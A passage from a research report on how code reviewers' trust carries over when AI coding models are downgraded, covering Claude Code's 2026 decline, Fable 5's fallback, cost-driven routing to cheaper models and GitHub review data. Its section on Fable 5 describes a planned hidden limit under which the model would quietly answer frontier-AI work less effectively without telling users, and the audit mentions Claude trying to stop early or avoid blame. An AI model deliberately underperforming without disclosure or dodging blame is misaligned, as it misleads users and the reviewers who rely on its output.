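Solomon and colleagues also write that "users often maintain trust even when updates reduce performance". If earlier research had shown this, it would be direct evidence that trust carries over after a downgrade. They attribute the claim to *Effect of model updates on user trust in AI systems*, by Yifan Zhang and six co-authors, which they list as pages 379 to 390 of the proceedings of the 2020 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces.

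dblp's contents list for the conference, *25th IUI 2020* (2020), does not include this paper. The cited pages contain articles on driver drowsiness, charts of data over time and software that helps people concentrate at work. Searches for the title elsewhere also find nothing. The reference may be a garbled version of a real one, but the claim has no evidence until someone identifies the real reference.

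In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, people's trust fell when the AI got worse, but the AI was making mistakes that anyone could see. If a weaker coding model's errors are harder to spot, reviewers might keep more of the trust they had in its predecessor.

None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people that a model had become worse, which reviewers would need to know after a downgrade. Providers don't always announce downgrades plainly, as Anthropic's handling of Claude in 2026 illustrates, and a label on each code change would reach reviewers who never see the announcements. No one has tested whether a notice or a label would make reviewers look more closely, and at the right parts of the code. The results so far suggest that the wording matters, since describing a model only as "updated" could raise trust in it even when it has become worse.

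## Claude in 2026: an unannounced drop in quality and an automatic fallback

Software teams using Anthropic's models experienced two downgrades in 2026. In the spring, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, did worse work for much of a seven-week period while the displayed model names stayed the same. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests to an older model with a notice and, for about two days, performed below its full ability on others without one. Nobody measured how closely people reviewed code before and after either event. The evidence consists of Anthropic's own account, one developer's logs, benchmark scores and many complaints.

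### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the decline to three changes in the software around the models. The models were the same, and companies that called them directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) had none of these problems.

| Change | In force | What Anthropic's tests had shown | What users got |
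|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much faster on most tasks | Less thinking, unless they raised the setting |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | No problem | Forgetful, repetitive work in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Limit on the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing | Lower coding quality |

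Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. A dialog in Claude Code explained the new default, so users could have known about the change. They soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and made the effort setting more visible. Most people still stayed on medium, perhaps because they found it good enough or never thought about it.

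The second change was a mistake. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when someone came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept deleting it at every later step. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews as well as Anthropic's tests, and finding the cause took over a week. When Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. One bug is weak evidence of how the two models compare in general, but it shows how a downgrade could weaken code review as well as code writing if a team uses the same model for both.

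The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a test) and usually at most 100 in its final answer. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, too small for any individual user to measure. If that means a fall from, say, 80% of tasks correct to 77%, a user would need to run nearly 3,000 tasks before the change and as many after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop statistically.

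### Why the causes were hard to separate

Only the first two changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, and for six days in April none of the three was in effect. They were hard to tell apart mainly because they affected different people, so users who compared notes would have described different problems that began at different times. The first change didn't affect anyone who had set the effort by hand, and the second didn't affect anyone who finished each session in one sitting. The length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users could easily have mistaken its effects for quirks of the new model.

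Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Not all of its staff were using the public version of Claude Code, and its standard tests didn't reproduce the problems. Such complaints are also common across the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in 2023, which OpenAI denied.

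Outside tests could mislead as well. In April, a company called BridgeMind announced in a widely shared post that Opus 4.6 was inventing facts 98% more often than before. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, reported critics' finding that the two test runs had used different numbers of tasks, and that results on the shared tasks had hardly changed. His article appeared on April 13, during a period of real decline but in a gap when none of Anthropic's three changes was in force.

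### The audit of one developer's logs

The best-known evidence from users is an audit that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed on Claude Code's public issue tracker. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates it to April 2, five days before Anthropic restored the higher effort setting. She filed it under a pseudonym, but PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that she had earlier linked to the account in a LinkedIn post.

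The logs belonged to another developer, Ben Vanik, who also published the text under his user name. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. Vanik had Claude Opus 4.6 analyze the logs and write up the results.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file Claude hadn't recently read | Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls |
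|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

In the last days of March, interruptions reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, about 12 times the original rate. Claude also rewrote whole files twice as often instead of making small edits, and it broke the project's written coding rules more often.

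These figures come from one person doing unusually demanding work, and the good period is short. The table's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first two weeks, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the later periods. Some of the audit's other figures are unreliable. It reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March, but it counts only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts in February. Each prompt needs at least one request. The audit also emphasizes that a script flagged Claude for trying to stop early or avoid blame 173 times after March 8 and never before. Vanik wrote the script because of that behaviour, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script didn't exist yet.

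The larger dispute is about the cause. The audit attributes the drop in quality to a cut in how long Claude thought before acting. Vanik's logs stopped showing Claude's thinking after early March, so the audit estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each thinking block. The two lengths were closely correlated (0.97) where the logs included both. The estimated median fell from 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of February.

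Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said Anthropic had only stopped displaying the thinking, not reduced it. He attributed the February drop to the launch of Opus 4.6 on February 9, when Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. Vanik replied that he had turned that feature off and set effort to the maximum, and still saw about a tenth as much thinking as before, although the figure in his own audit is about a quarter.

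Cherny's objection about hidden thinking doesn't affect the counts of files read and edited, which are the strongest part of the audit. The dates he gives fit those counts, since files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the week after. Anthropic's April account fits less well, because the first change it lists came on March 4, after most of the fall in the table. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the audit's symptoms match the three causes closely, although Anthropic didn't confirm every claim. That seems right for March but doesn't explain the fall in February. A fourth change may have affected Vanik, or his work may have become harder.

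### Whether anyone reviewed more closely

The audit is more useful here as a record of how one experienced developer behaved during a downgrade. At first he supervised less. In February he ran one to three Claude sessions at a time, and the results were good enough that in early March he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects. By then Claude was already reading less than half as many files per edit as before. This looks like carry-over, because he spread his attention more thinly based on past results while the agent's behavior was getting worse.

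This isn't proof, since reading fewer files doesn't necessarily lead to worse code, and Vanik was happy with what he merged in February. But one Hacker News commenter, linking to a later remark on Laurenzo's complaint, wrote that her team had to stop work and check everything it had shipped in the past six weeks. If that is accurate, many defects had escaped review before anyone reacted.

After March 8, Vanik stopped running parallel sessions and went back to supervising one at a time. He wrote the script to catch bad behaviour automatically, and the word "review" became a third more common in his prompts. He sent almost the same number of prompts in March as in February, which suggests that he supervised more closely by taking on less work rather than simply working harder. This is the clearest case of increased scrutiny in either episode, but it came about three weeks after the measured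 change in Claude's behaviour, and only once the problems were too obvious to miss.

The twelvefold rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer watching than it seems, because people also interrupt more when the model makes more mistakes. From the first period in the table to the third, interruptions rose less than sevenfold, while edits to unread files rose nearly twelvefold, from about 4 to 52 per 1,000 tool calls. If those edits are a fair guide to mistakes, Vanik may have been catching a smaller share of mistakes than before.

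Another user who answered bcherny wrote that an inconsistent model is worse than a bad one, because everything then needs intense review, and that he would probably cancel his subscription. A second reviewed Claude's code carefully and had a competing model check it too. A third had mostly stopped using Claude Code because it needed so much supervision. Some changed settings instead of reviewing more. One of them hadn't known that the default effort was now medium "until the quality of output nosedived", and lost about a day fixing things. He had either missed the notices or not connected them with his work.

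A few saw no decline. One of them broke all his work into small tasks and committed each separately, so he may have avoided the fault in idle sessions. Another suspected that people were comparing the easy start of a project with the harder work of extending it. People can mistake a change in the task for a change in the model, as with the face searches.

Press reports add more complaints but say little about how people reviewed code. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that users accused Anthropic of not being candid about its changes. On April 24, Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that security professionals had warned about the quality of the code. Someone who cancels has clearly lost trust, but that doesn't show whether they checked the last month's code more carefully. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis*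 (2026), users assumed they were the problem. A developer who believes that may rewrite the prompt and go on trusting the model.

Most users may well have noticed nothing, but they can't be counted from complaints they didn't make. The closest evidence of their number is Anthropic's remark that most users kept the medium default. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools almost daily, was probably exposed to the second fault more than most. Willison (2026) estimated that he spends more time in sessions he has left for an hour or more than in fresh ones, and he had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's explanation. He called the complaints "grounded in real problems" but didn't mention having seen any of those problems himself.

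A drop in quality is hardest to notice when nobody watches the model work. InfoQ quotes a user who found that drops were obvious in conversation but went unnoticed in automated pipelines until several tasks later. Other users had discovered that Claude Code hands some jobs to the much cheaper Haiku more often than they expected, and that this is visible only in its detailed logs. Someone reviewing a finished pull request is in much the same position as someone running a pipeline, because the reviewer sees the edit but not the files that Claude failed to read first.

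### Fable 5's fallback and its hidden limit

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, which are programs that check each request for sensitive subjects. The *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists four such subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and showed the user which model had handled them. In the API, a flagged request failed with a stated reason unless the developer had turned on a fallback.

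Even this visible switch was easy to lose track of. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done what. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the switch could happen partway through a task, so one piece of work could come from two models. A code reviewer who sees only the finished change has less information than those testers had.

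When asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems for training large models or designing AI chips, Fable 5 was originally meant to keep answering, but less effectively, rather than visibly switch to another model. Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal signals or add a small specially trained component. The first version of the system card, which Ready (2026) quotes at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

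Anthropic argued that helping other developers build powerful models faster could be dangerous if their safety measures didn't keep up. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would also stop those most willing to break the terms. These are reasons for having a limit, but the quoted passage gives no reason for hiding it. Presumably, competitors can't react to a limit they don't know about. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of anonymous notes on the original card, Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

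Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, objected that ordinary companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. He had trained his own models to rank search results and saw no clear line between that and the work Anthropic meant to restrict. If he got a bad answer, he could not tell whether the model was confused, his problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect. Willison (2026) relayed the criticism the next day and called the policy one of the card's more eyebrow-raising details.

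If Anthropic's estimate is right, very few people would ever have met the limit. But Ready's objection applies to many more, because anyone whose work comes near the subject could suspect that the limit had affected their answers. For a reviewer, the hidden limit would have been worse than the spring's decline in one respect, because it affected only one kind of work, and a good record on everything else would have misled the reviewer about the answers that Anthropic had weakened. Someone who did notice those failures might also have concluded that Fable was poor in general, and then checked its other work more than necessary.

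On June 11, two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with the same fallback to Opus it used for the other subjects, and revised the card.

### The loss of access and the return

The next day Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether after the US export-control directive, and it restored access on July 1. Every team that had moved to Fable had to use something else for those 19 days, so the change was obvious. The return was harder to interpret because the model had the same name but an additional cybersecurity classifier.

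The AI training and testing company Mercor ran the same coding benchmark, APEX-SWE, on both versions. Half of the tasks involve building and connecting systems, and the rest involve debugging from telemetry, the records that running software produces. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the June results, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the later ones.

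| APEX-SWE tasks solved at the first attempt | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after its return | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% | about 47% |
| Debugging | 69.7% | 50.3% | about 44% |
| All tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

The two approximate figures for Opus follow from its overall score and the 26-point lead in debugging that Mercor reported for Fable. Nearly all of the fall is in debugging, where the share of failed tasks rose from 30% to 50%. On Mercor's separate test of professional office work, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%. A reviewer who relied on a headline about Fable losing ten points would therefore have been too suspicious of most of its work and would have trusted its bug fixes too much.

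Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. If those switches explain the whole fall, and Opus did as well on the flagged tasks as on debugging in general, about three-quarters of the debugging tasks must have gone to Opus. Mercor doesn't report the share. Switching models mid-task might also hurt performance, in which case a smaller share would explain the fall.

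A developer who learned in June that Fable was excellent at finding bugs would have returned in July to a product with the same name but results close to Opus's. Its performance at building new features, which many people would try first, would not have revealed the drop. Workers in the assembly-line game had the same problem when an update introduced new kinds of error.

### ChatGPT's automatic choice of model

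OpenAI had a similar problem a year earlier. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing for each message between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether tools were needed, and whether the user had asked the model to think harder. The day after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the switching software had failed for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

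The failure was in effect an unannounced downgrade, because users saw the name GPT-5 throughout. People who first tried the model that day had no earlier experience of it for comparison, so some may have formed a low opinion that was out of date by the next morning. Fable's fallback was better in this respect because it showed the weaker model's own name.

### What a notice leaves out

Anthropic's notices have become more informative since June. According to its help pages, when a Fable request falls back to another model, the user sees an explanation and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic now sends flagged biology, chemistry and frontier AI requests to Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques to Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a developer can trigger a switch without typing anything sensitive.

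So the user learns that a switch happened, when, and which model took over. The user can then correctly assign blame for a bad answer, which Ready couldn't have done under the hidden limit. The help pages contain much less information about quality. Anthropic describes Opus to Fable users as "a highly capable model". It calls the replacement a "less capable model" in the equivalent article for Opus 5, where the fallback is a tier further down. Both descriptions can be true, but neither helps anyone decide how long to spend on a review.

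The missing information matters because the same notice would have appeared whether the switch made failures much more likely or hardly affected quality. In Mercor's June figures, switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 raised the share of failed tasks from 39% to about 53% in building systems, and from 30% to about 56% in debugging. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable scored 55.6% when refusals counted as failures and 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. The higher score was the second best of any model, so a science question that fell back to Opus probably needed little extra checking.

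After a fallback from Opus 5 or 5.5, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so a lot of work can also follow a single notice. A developer who dismisses the message in the morning could still be using the weaker model in the afternoon, on tasks that would never have triggered a classifier. The answers are labeled, but a pull request made from them isn't unless somebody adds a label.

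## Companies that send coding work to cheaper models

During the spring and summer when Anthropic's customers experienced downgrades they hadn't chosen, many companies deliberately moved coding work to cheaper models. These cases closely resemble the situation this report covers because they involve professional developers, real code and a lasting change of model. The companies' published accounts cover spending and test results in detail, but not whether anyone reviewed the cheaper models' code more closely.

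### Why companies cut back in 2026

Early in the year, technology executives praised employees for using as much AI as possible, a fad called "tokenmaxxing". By July, many companies were trying to spend less. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain, who said that large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, the figure she gave as an example, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. Wang also saw people using Opus for everything, including emails. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR, in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, that some startups had switched to cheaper Chinese models.

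Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said in Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) that he had seen companies accidentally go from spending almost nothing on AI to spending tens of millions of dollars a month. Databricks sells software that limits such spending, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem, but other accounts agree with his.

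Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, spoke to developers at 15 businesses, and about half had decided to let spending rise and measure the results. A software company with about 2,000 employees cut its costs by 30% by changing the default model. At a much larger one, the main coding tool starts on Sonnet every time, so developers who prefer Opus but forget to select it end up using a weaker model. An online retailer, however, banned anything weaker than Opus 4.7 for coding, because a slight error in live software could lead to hours of work.

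### How Databricks chooses a model for each task

Databricks has published the most detailed account of sending coding work to cheaper models. Thousands of its engineers use coding agents every day. All their requests pass through a gateway, central software that records the user, model and cost. Engineers used to get the most expensive models by default. Databricks' *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026) recommends sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it.

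*Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, by Mathur, Zhou and colleagues, describes software that chooses which model handles a coding request. A small, fast model reads the developer's request and labels it by what part of the system will change, what code or error message it includes, the apparent problem and how contained the fix looks. The router starts from a medium-sized model and uses the labels to move to a larger or smaller one. In the company's tests, the router had no access to the codebase itself.

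The router normally keeps the same model for the whole session to save money. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, and a new model would have to process the conversation from the beginning. Mathur and colleagues admit that this causes problems. A developer's first message is often a symptom or a rough idea, but the router "reads that first message and commits". Developers also reuse a session for new tasks, and nothing prompts the router to choose again.

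Databricks is therefore starting with jobs whose instructions are machine-written and complete from the start, including subagent tasks, batch migrations and automated reviews of pull requests. A cheaper model may therefore check the code as well as write it. According to Databricks' *Smart Routing* documentation, the agent shows which model each subagent used and sometimes why. A colleague who sees only the pull request may never see this information, as with Anthropic's fallback labels.

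*How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*, by Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, explains that engineers also have two spending limits. A daily limit catches accidents, such as a program that starts a hundred agents, and engineers can raise it by clicking a button to confirm that the spending is intentional. A monthly limit is set high enough that most engineers never reach it, and raising it requires a manager's approval. When Databricks had only a single monthly limit, between 500 and 1,000 engineers hit it every month.

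Databricks also describes "downshifting", which moves a developer who has reached a spending limit to a cheaper model instead of cutting off access. The switch depends on spending rather than the difficulty of the task. Developers probably spend most during long, demanding work, so the weaker model could take over when the task is hardest.

### What Databricks measured

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues compared models on tasks made from the company's own pull requests. They gave each model a description of the goal, then checked its code with tests they hadn't shown it.

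| Model | Cost per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $1.94 | 87% |
| GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download | $1.28 | Statistically tied with Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | $2.09 | 81% |

Sonnet was cheaper per token than Opus but used 1.9 times as many tokens, so a team that switched from Opus to Sonnet to save money would have paid more for worse results. GLM cost a third less than Opus with no measurable loss of quality, so reviewers might have been right to keep the same level of scrutiny after switching to it.

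The cheapest models performed much worse. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* gives pass rates of 82% to 90% for the top group and 51% to 60% for the bottom group, which included Haiku 4.5. Gaba and colleagues still concluded that Databricks should send more work to models of that class, because so much of the work is simple. With the router, the company's tasks cost 65% as much as with Opus 5, and the results were better than those of any single model.

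According to EconoTimes' *Databricks says coding agent changes cut AI costs by about half* (2026), Databricks has since lowered its agents' default reasoning effort and used lighter software around them, changes that the model's name doesn't reveal. Costs fell by about half, with comparable quality on the company's internal benchmark. Anthropic made the same kind of cut to Claude Code in March and later reversed it.

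Gaba and colleagues limited the benchmark to self-contained changes with high-quality tests, because they needed the tests for grading. The results are therefore least informative about badly tested code, where careful human review is the main protection.

### What the companies report about review

Databricks' posts on costs, budgets, routing and benchmarking don't cover whether people review code differently when a cheaper model wrote it. To judge its router, the company tracks which models handle its sessions, how many sessions the chosen model finishes and how much money the router saves. None of these measures would reveal an error that a reviewer missed, since a session can finish with faulty code.

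The company's engineers know that review is under strain. Summify's machine-written summary of a talk by one of them lists code review among the bottlenecks the engineer described, along with a risk of silent bugs if testing doesn't keep pace. That concern is about the amount of AI-written code, whichever model produces it. Wendell discussed costs again in October, in Software Engineering Daily's *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026). The programme's description lists falling model prices and routing among the main ways to save money.

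The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase took a similar approach. Chief executive Brian Armstrong wrote in a June post that the company was trying two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, as defaults, while encouraging engineers to choose the right model for each task (quoted in EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*). According to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*, Coinbase's measures halved its AI spending even as its token use kept growing.

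Coinbase shows how much AI each developer uses but sets no cap. Armstrong's rule is "The more you spend on AI, the more impact we expect". This gives developers a reason to stay on the cheap default even when a task needs a stronger model. The extra time a colleague spends reviewing the result probably doesn't count against the developer who chose the cheaper model, so a company could record lower AI spending while its total costs rise.

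The closest thing to evidence about how closely people review code comes from a staff engineer at a financial technology company who spoke to Gergely. Some developers there spend $500 a day on Claude Code, and code review has become the bottleneck. Management encourages people to use AI for reviews, but the engineer's team "will not blindly trust AI". The engineer was stating an attitude to AI in general, and the company hadn't yet moved to cheaper models.

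### When extra review cancels the saving

The full cost of a change includes more than tokens:

cost per accepted change = model cost + review time × wage + chance of an escaped defect × its damage

Amazon's new model Ergo, released on December 1, provides figures for the first term. Amazon (2026) tested it on tasks from its own businesses. Ergo passed 65.4% at an average cost of $1.41, while Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo did the work at a tenth of Opus's cost, which puts Opus at about $14.10. The saving of $12.69 per attempt would pay for less than eight minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour.

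Failures rise from about 15 to 35 in 100 tasks, but Amazon's grading caught all of them. In ordinary work, a team's own tests would also reject many faulty changes before anyone read them, and another attempt by Ergo costs little. The dangerous changes are the faulty ones that pass the team's tests, because their defects can stay hidden.

The table below assumes that the team's tests catch 80% of faulty attempts and that every rejected task goes back to the same model with the same chance of success. It also assumes that a 15-minute review at $100 an hour catches half of the remaining faults. In the last column, reviewers take 30 minutes and catch 84% of them, which is enough to reduce Ergo's escaped defects to Opus's level.

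| Per accepted change | Opus 5.5, 15-minute review | Ergo, 15-minute review | Ergo, 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $16 | $2 | $2 |
| Review cost | $25 | $26 | $54 |
| Escaped defects per 100 changes | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Total if an escaped defect costs $200 | $45 | $39 | $60 |
| Total if an escaped defect costs $1,000 | $59 | $79 | $74 |

If reviewers don't change their habits, Ergo is cheaper as long as an escaped defect costs less than about $400, or four hours of a developer's time. The retailer that worried that each slight error would mean hours of work would be near that threshold.

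In this example, closer review makes Ergo as safe as Opus, but at a higher total cost. Ergo would be cheaper overall only if reviewers could reach the same standard in under 22 minutes, just seven more than they spent before. A company could therefore lose money after a downgrade whether its reviewers carry on as before or review more closely.

The break-even point depends heavily on the tests and also on the price gap. If the tests catch 95% of faulty attempts instead of 80%, an escaped defect has to cost about $1,600 before Opus becomes the better choice. Bien, in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, ran each model once on a podcast transcript, which isn't a coding task, and paid $0.21 to $0.35 for Ergo and $1.04 for Opus, or three to five times as much. If Opus cost only four times as much as Ergo for code, the break-even point in the original example would drop from $400 to about $110.

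Two of the assumptions favor Ergo. A task it fails once is probably hard, so a second attempt is more likely to fail than the first. A team could send those tasks to Opus, but the reviewer would still get the 7 in 100 first attempts that are wrong and pass the tests. Amazon also graded the quality of the models' code, and Ergo scored 32.1 to Opus's 49.6. If untidy code takes longer to read, 15 minutes may not be enough to catch even half the faults.

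When the price gap is small, the saving pays for even less review. In Databricks' benchmark, switching from Opus 4.8 to GLM 5.2 saved 66 cents a task, which pays for 24 seconds of review at $100 an hour. The saving may be larger in practice because real sessions can cost far more than benchmark tasks, as they do for the developers who spend $500 a day. But review costs a company more than the reviewer's hourly wage when finished changes are already waiting for a reviewer.

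### Easy tasks and misjudged ones

These calculations all use average failure rates, but a company that routes its work well doesn't give the cheap model average tasks, so it should use the model's failure rate on the tasks it does assign. Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public coding test (74.2% to 71.3%), but much lower on Amazon's own test of very long tasks (20.5% to 60.1%). A team that used Ergo only for work like the tasks in DeepSWE would have no reason to review its changes more closely than Opus's.

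Databricks' figures are also consistent with this argument. Gaba and colleagues classed about a quarter of the engineers' requests as low in complexity and about 60% as medium. If a quarter of the benchmark's tasks were also easy, a model that passed 55% overall could have passed every easy task and 40% of the rest. Sending it flag changes and small configuration edits would then be safe, despite its low overall score.

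The difficulty is recognising the easy tasks in advance. As a hypothetical example, suppose a router labels 100 tasks as easy, but 10 of them are hard. The cheap model fails on 3% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, while the strong model fails on 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones.

| Tasks labelled easy | Number | Cheap model's errors | Strong model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really easy | 90 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
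| Misjudged | 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100 | 10.7 | 5.8 |

Three-quarters of the cheap model's errors come from the 10% of tasks that the router misjudged. A reviewer who trusts the label expects 3 errors and so has good reason to review lightly. If light review catches 40% of errors, about 6 go undetected, more than three times as many as the reviewer would expect. The router would still look good in the company's records because it was right nine times out of ten.

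The reviewer may also have trouble noticing the mistake. The router classifies a task by the developer's description, and the pull request often begins with much the same description. If the router rated "fix the date format" as trivial, the reviewer will probably think it trivial too, even if the fix affects how the company calculates interest.

A weak model sometimes gives up, which makes the problem obvious. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, calls this the lucky outcome, because the model may instead work for a long time and produce confidently wrong pull requests that waste people's time or reach users. He recommends combining automatic routing with human judgement until routers improve.

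Knowing which model wrote the code doesn't tell a reviewer how closely to read it. At a company that routes tasks by difficulty, a cheaper model's name on a pull request suggests both a less capable author and an easier task, so a reviewer could reasonably check more or check less. But if the company has misjudged a hard task as easy, checking less is the wrong choice, because a weaker model has done difficult work.

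A task's difficulty becomes clearer once the work is under way, for example when an agent edits far more files than expected or keeps failing its tests. Mathur and colleagues want their router to use this evidence, either by choosing a model after a few exchanges or by reconsidering the choice partway through. Such a router would send fewer hard tasks to weak models, and it would also lead to more pull requests that one model started and another finished.

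## How people review AI-written pull requests on GitHub

Companies that moved to cheaper models have published little about how their developers review code, but open-source projects do much of their reviewing in public. On GitHub, anyone can see who commented on these projects' pull requests, when they commented, and whether the project merged the code. However, these records rarely show which model wrote the code.

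### Ordinary code review

A developer opens a pull request, which shows a description and the changed lines, and automated tests usually run on it. One or more colleagues then read the change, comment, ask for corrections and eventually approve it. Ideally they inspect the code carefully and discuss alternatives, but *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier findings that real reviews tend to involve few people, short discussions and quick approval.

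Reviewers often give little substantive feedback even on human-written changes, so light review of AI-written code does not by itself show misplaced trust. Judging whether trust is misplaced requires comparing it with how the same projects review code written by people.

### Who comments on AI-written changes

Duma and colleagues used AIDev, a public dataset of about 932,000 pull requests that identifies which ones came from coding agents. They kept only repositories (project codebases) starred by at least 100 GitHub users. Of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, 61.38% had no recorded review and about 23% had comments only from AI agents. People took part in the remaining 16%.

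Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, so their 61% includes any that a maintainer read in full and approved without commenting. The figure also averages across very different projects. In repositories that also supplied human-written pull requests for comparison, 29% of the AI-written ones had no review. In the other repositories, the share works out to about 74%. Some of those may be projects where one person works with an agent and has no colleague to ask for a review.

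The fairer comparison uses only the repositories with both kinds of pull request.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had a recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Of those reviewed, by people only | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Of those reviewed, by AI agents only | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Of those reviewed, by both | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Had any comment from a person (share of all) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

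People were about as likely to comment on AI-written pull requests as on human-written ones. Human-only review was much less common for AI-written pull requests (8% against 25%) because AI agents also commented on most of the ones that people reviewed. Some of those AI comments may just be replies to people who asked the agent to fix something.

On AI-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as asking it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and routine commands to other software, pull requests that people commented on averaged 1.4 human comments if AI wrote them and 2.4 if a person did.

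### Why comments don't measure scrutiny

The drop from 2.4 comments to 1.4 doesn't necessarily show a loss of scrutiny, because a reviewer often has to find a fault before telling an agent to fix it. With all human comments included, the averages are much closer, at 2.2 and 2.6. However, these counts may overstate scrutiny, because Duma and colleagues included remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which someone can type without reading the code. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

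*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more demanding, that the code had more faults, or that the agent needed several attempts to fix them.

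This ambiguity matters even more when a team changes models. In the earlier invented example, light review catches 2 defects in 100 changes from the strong model and 8 in 100 from the weak one. If reviewers write one comment for each defect they catch, switching to the weak model quadruples their comments, and a manager who tracked comments would wrongly conclude that they had become more careful.

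### What reviewers say they do differently

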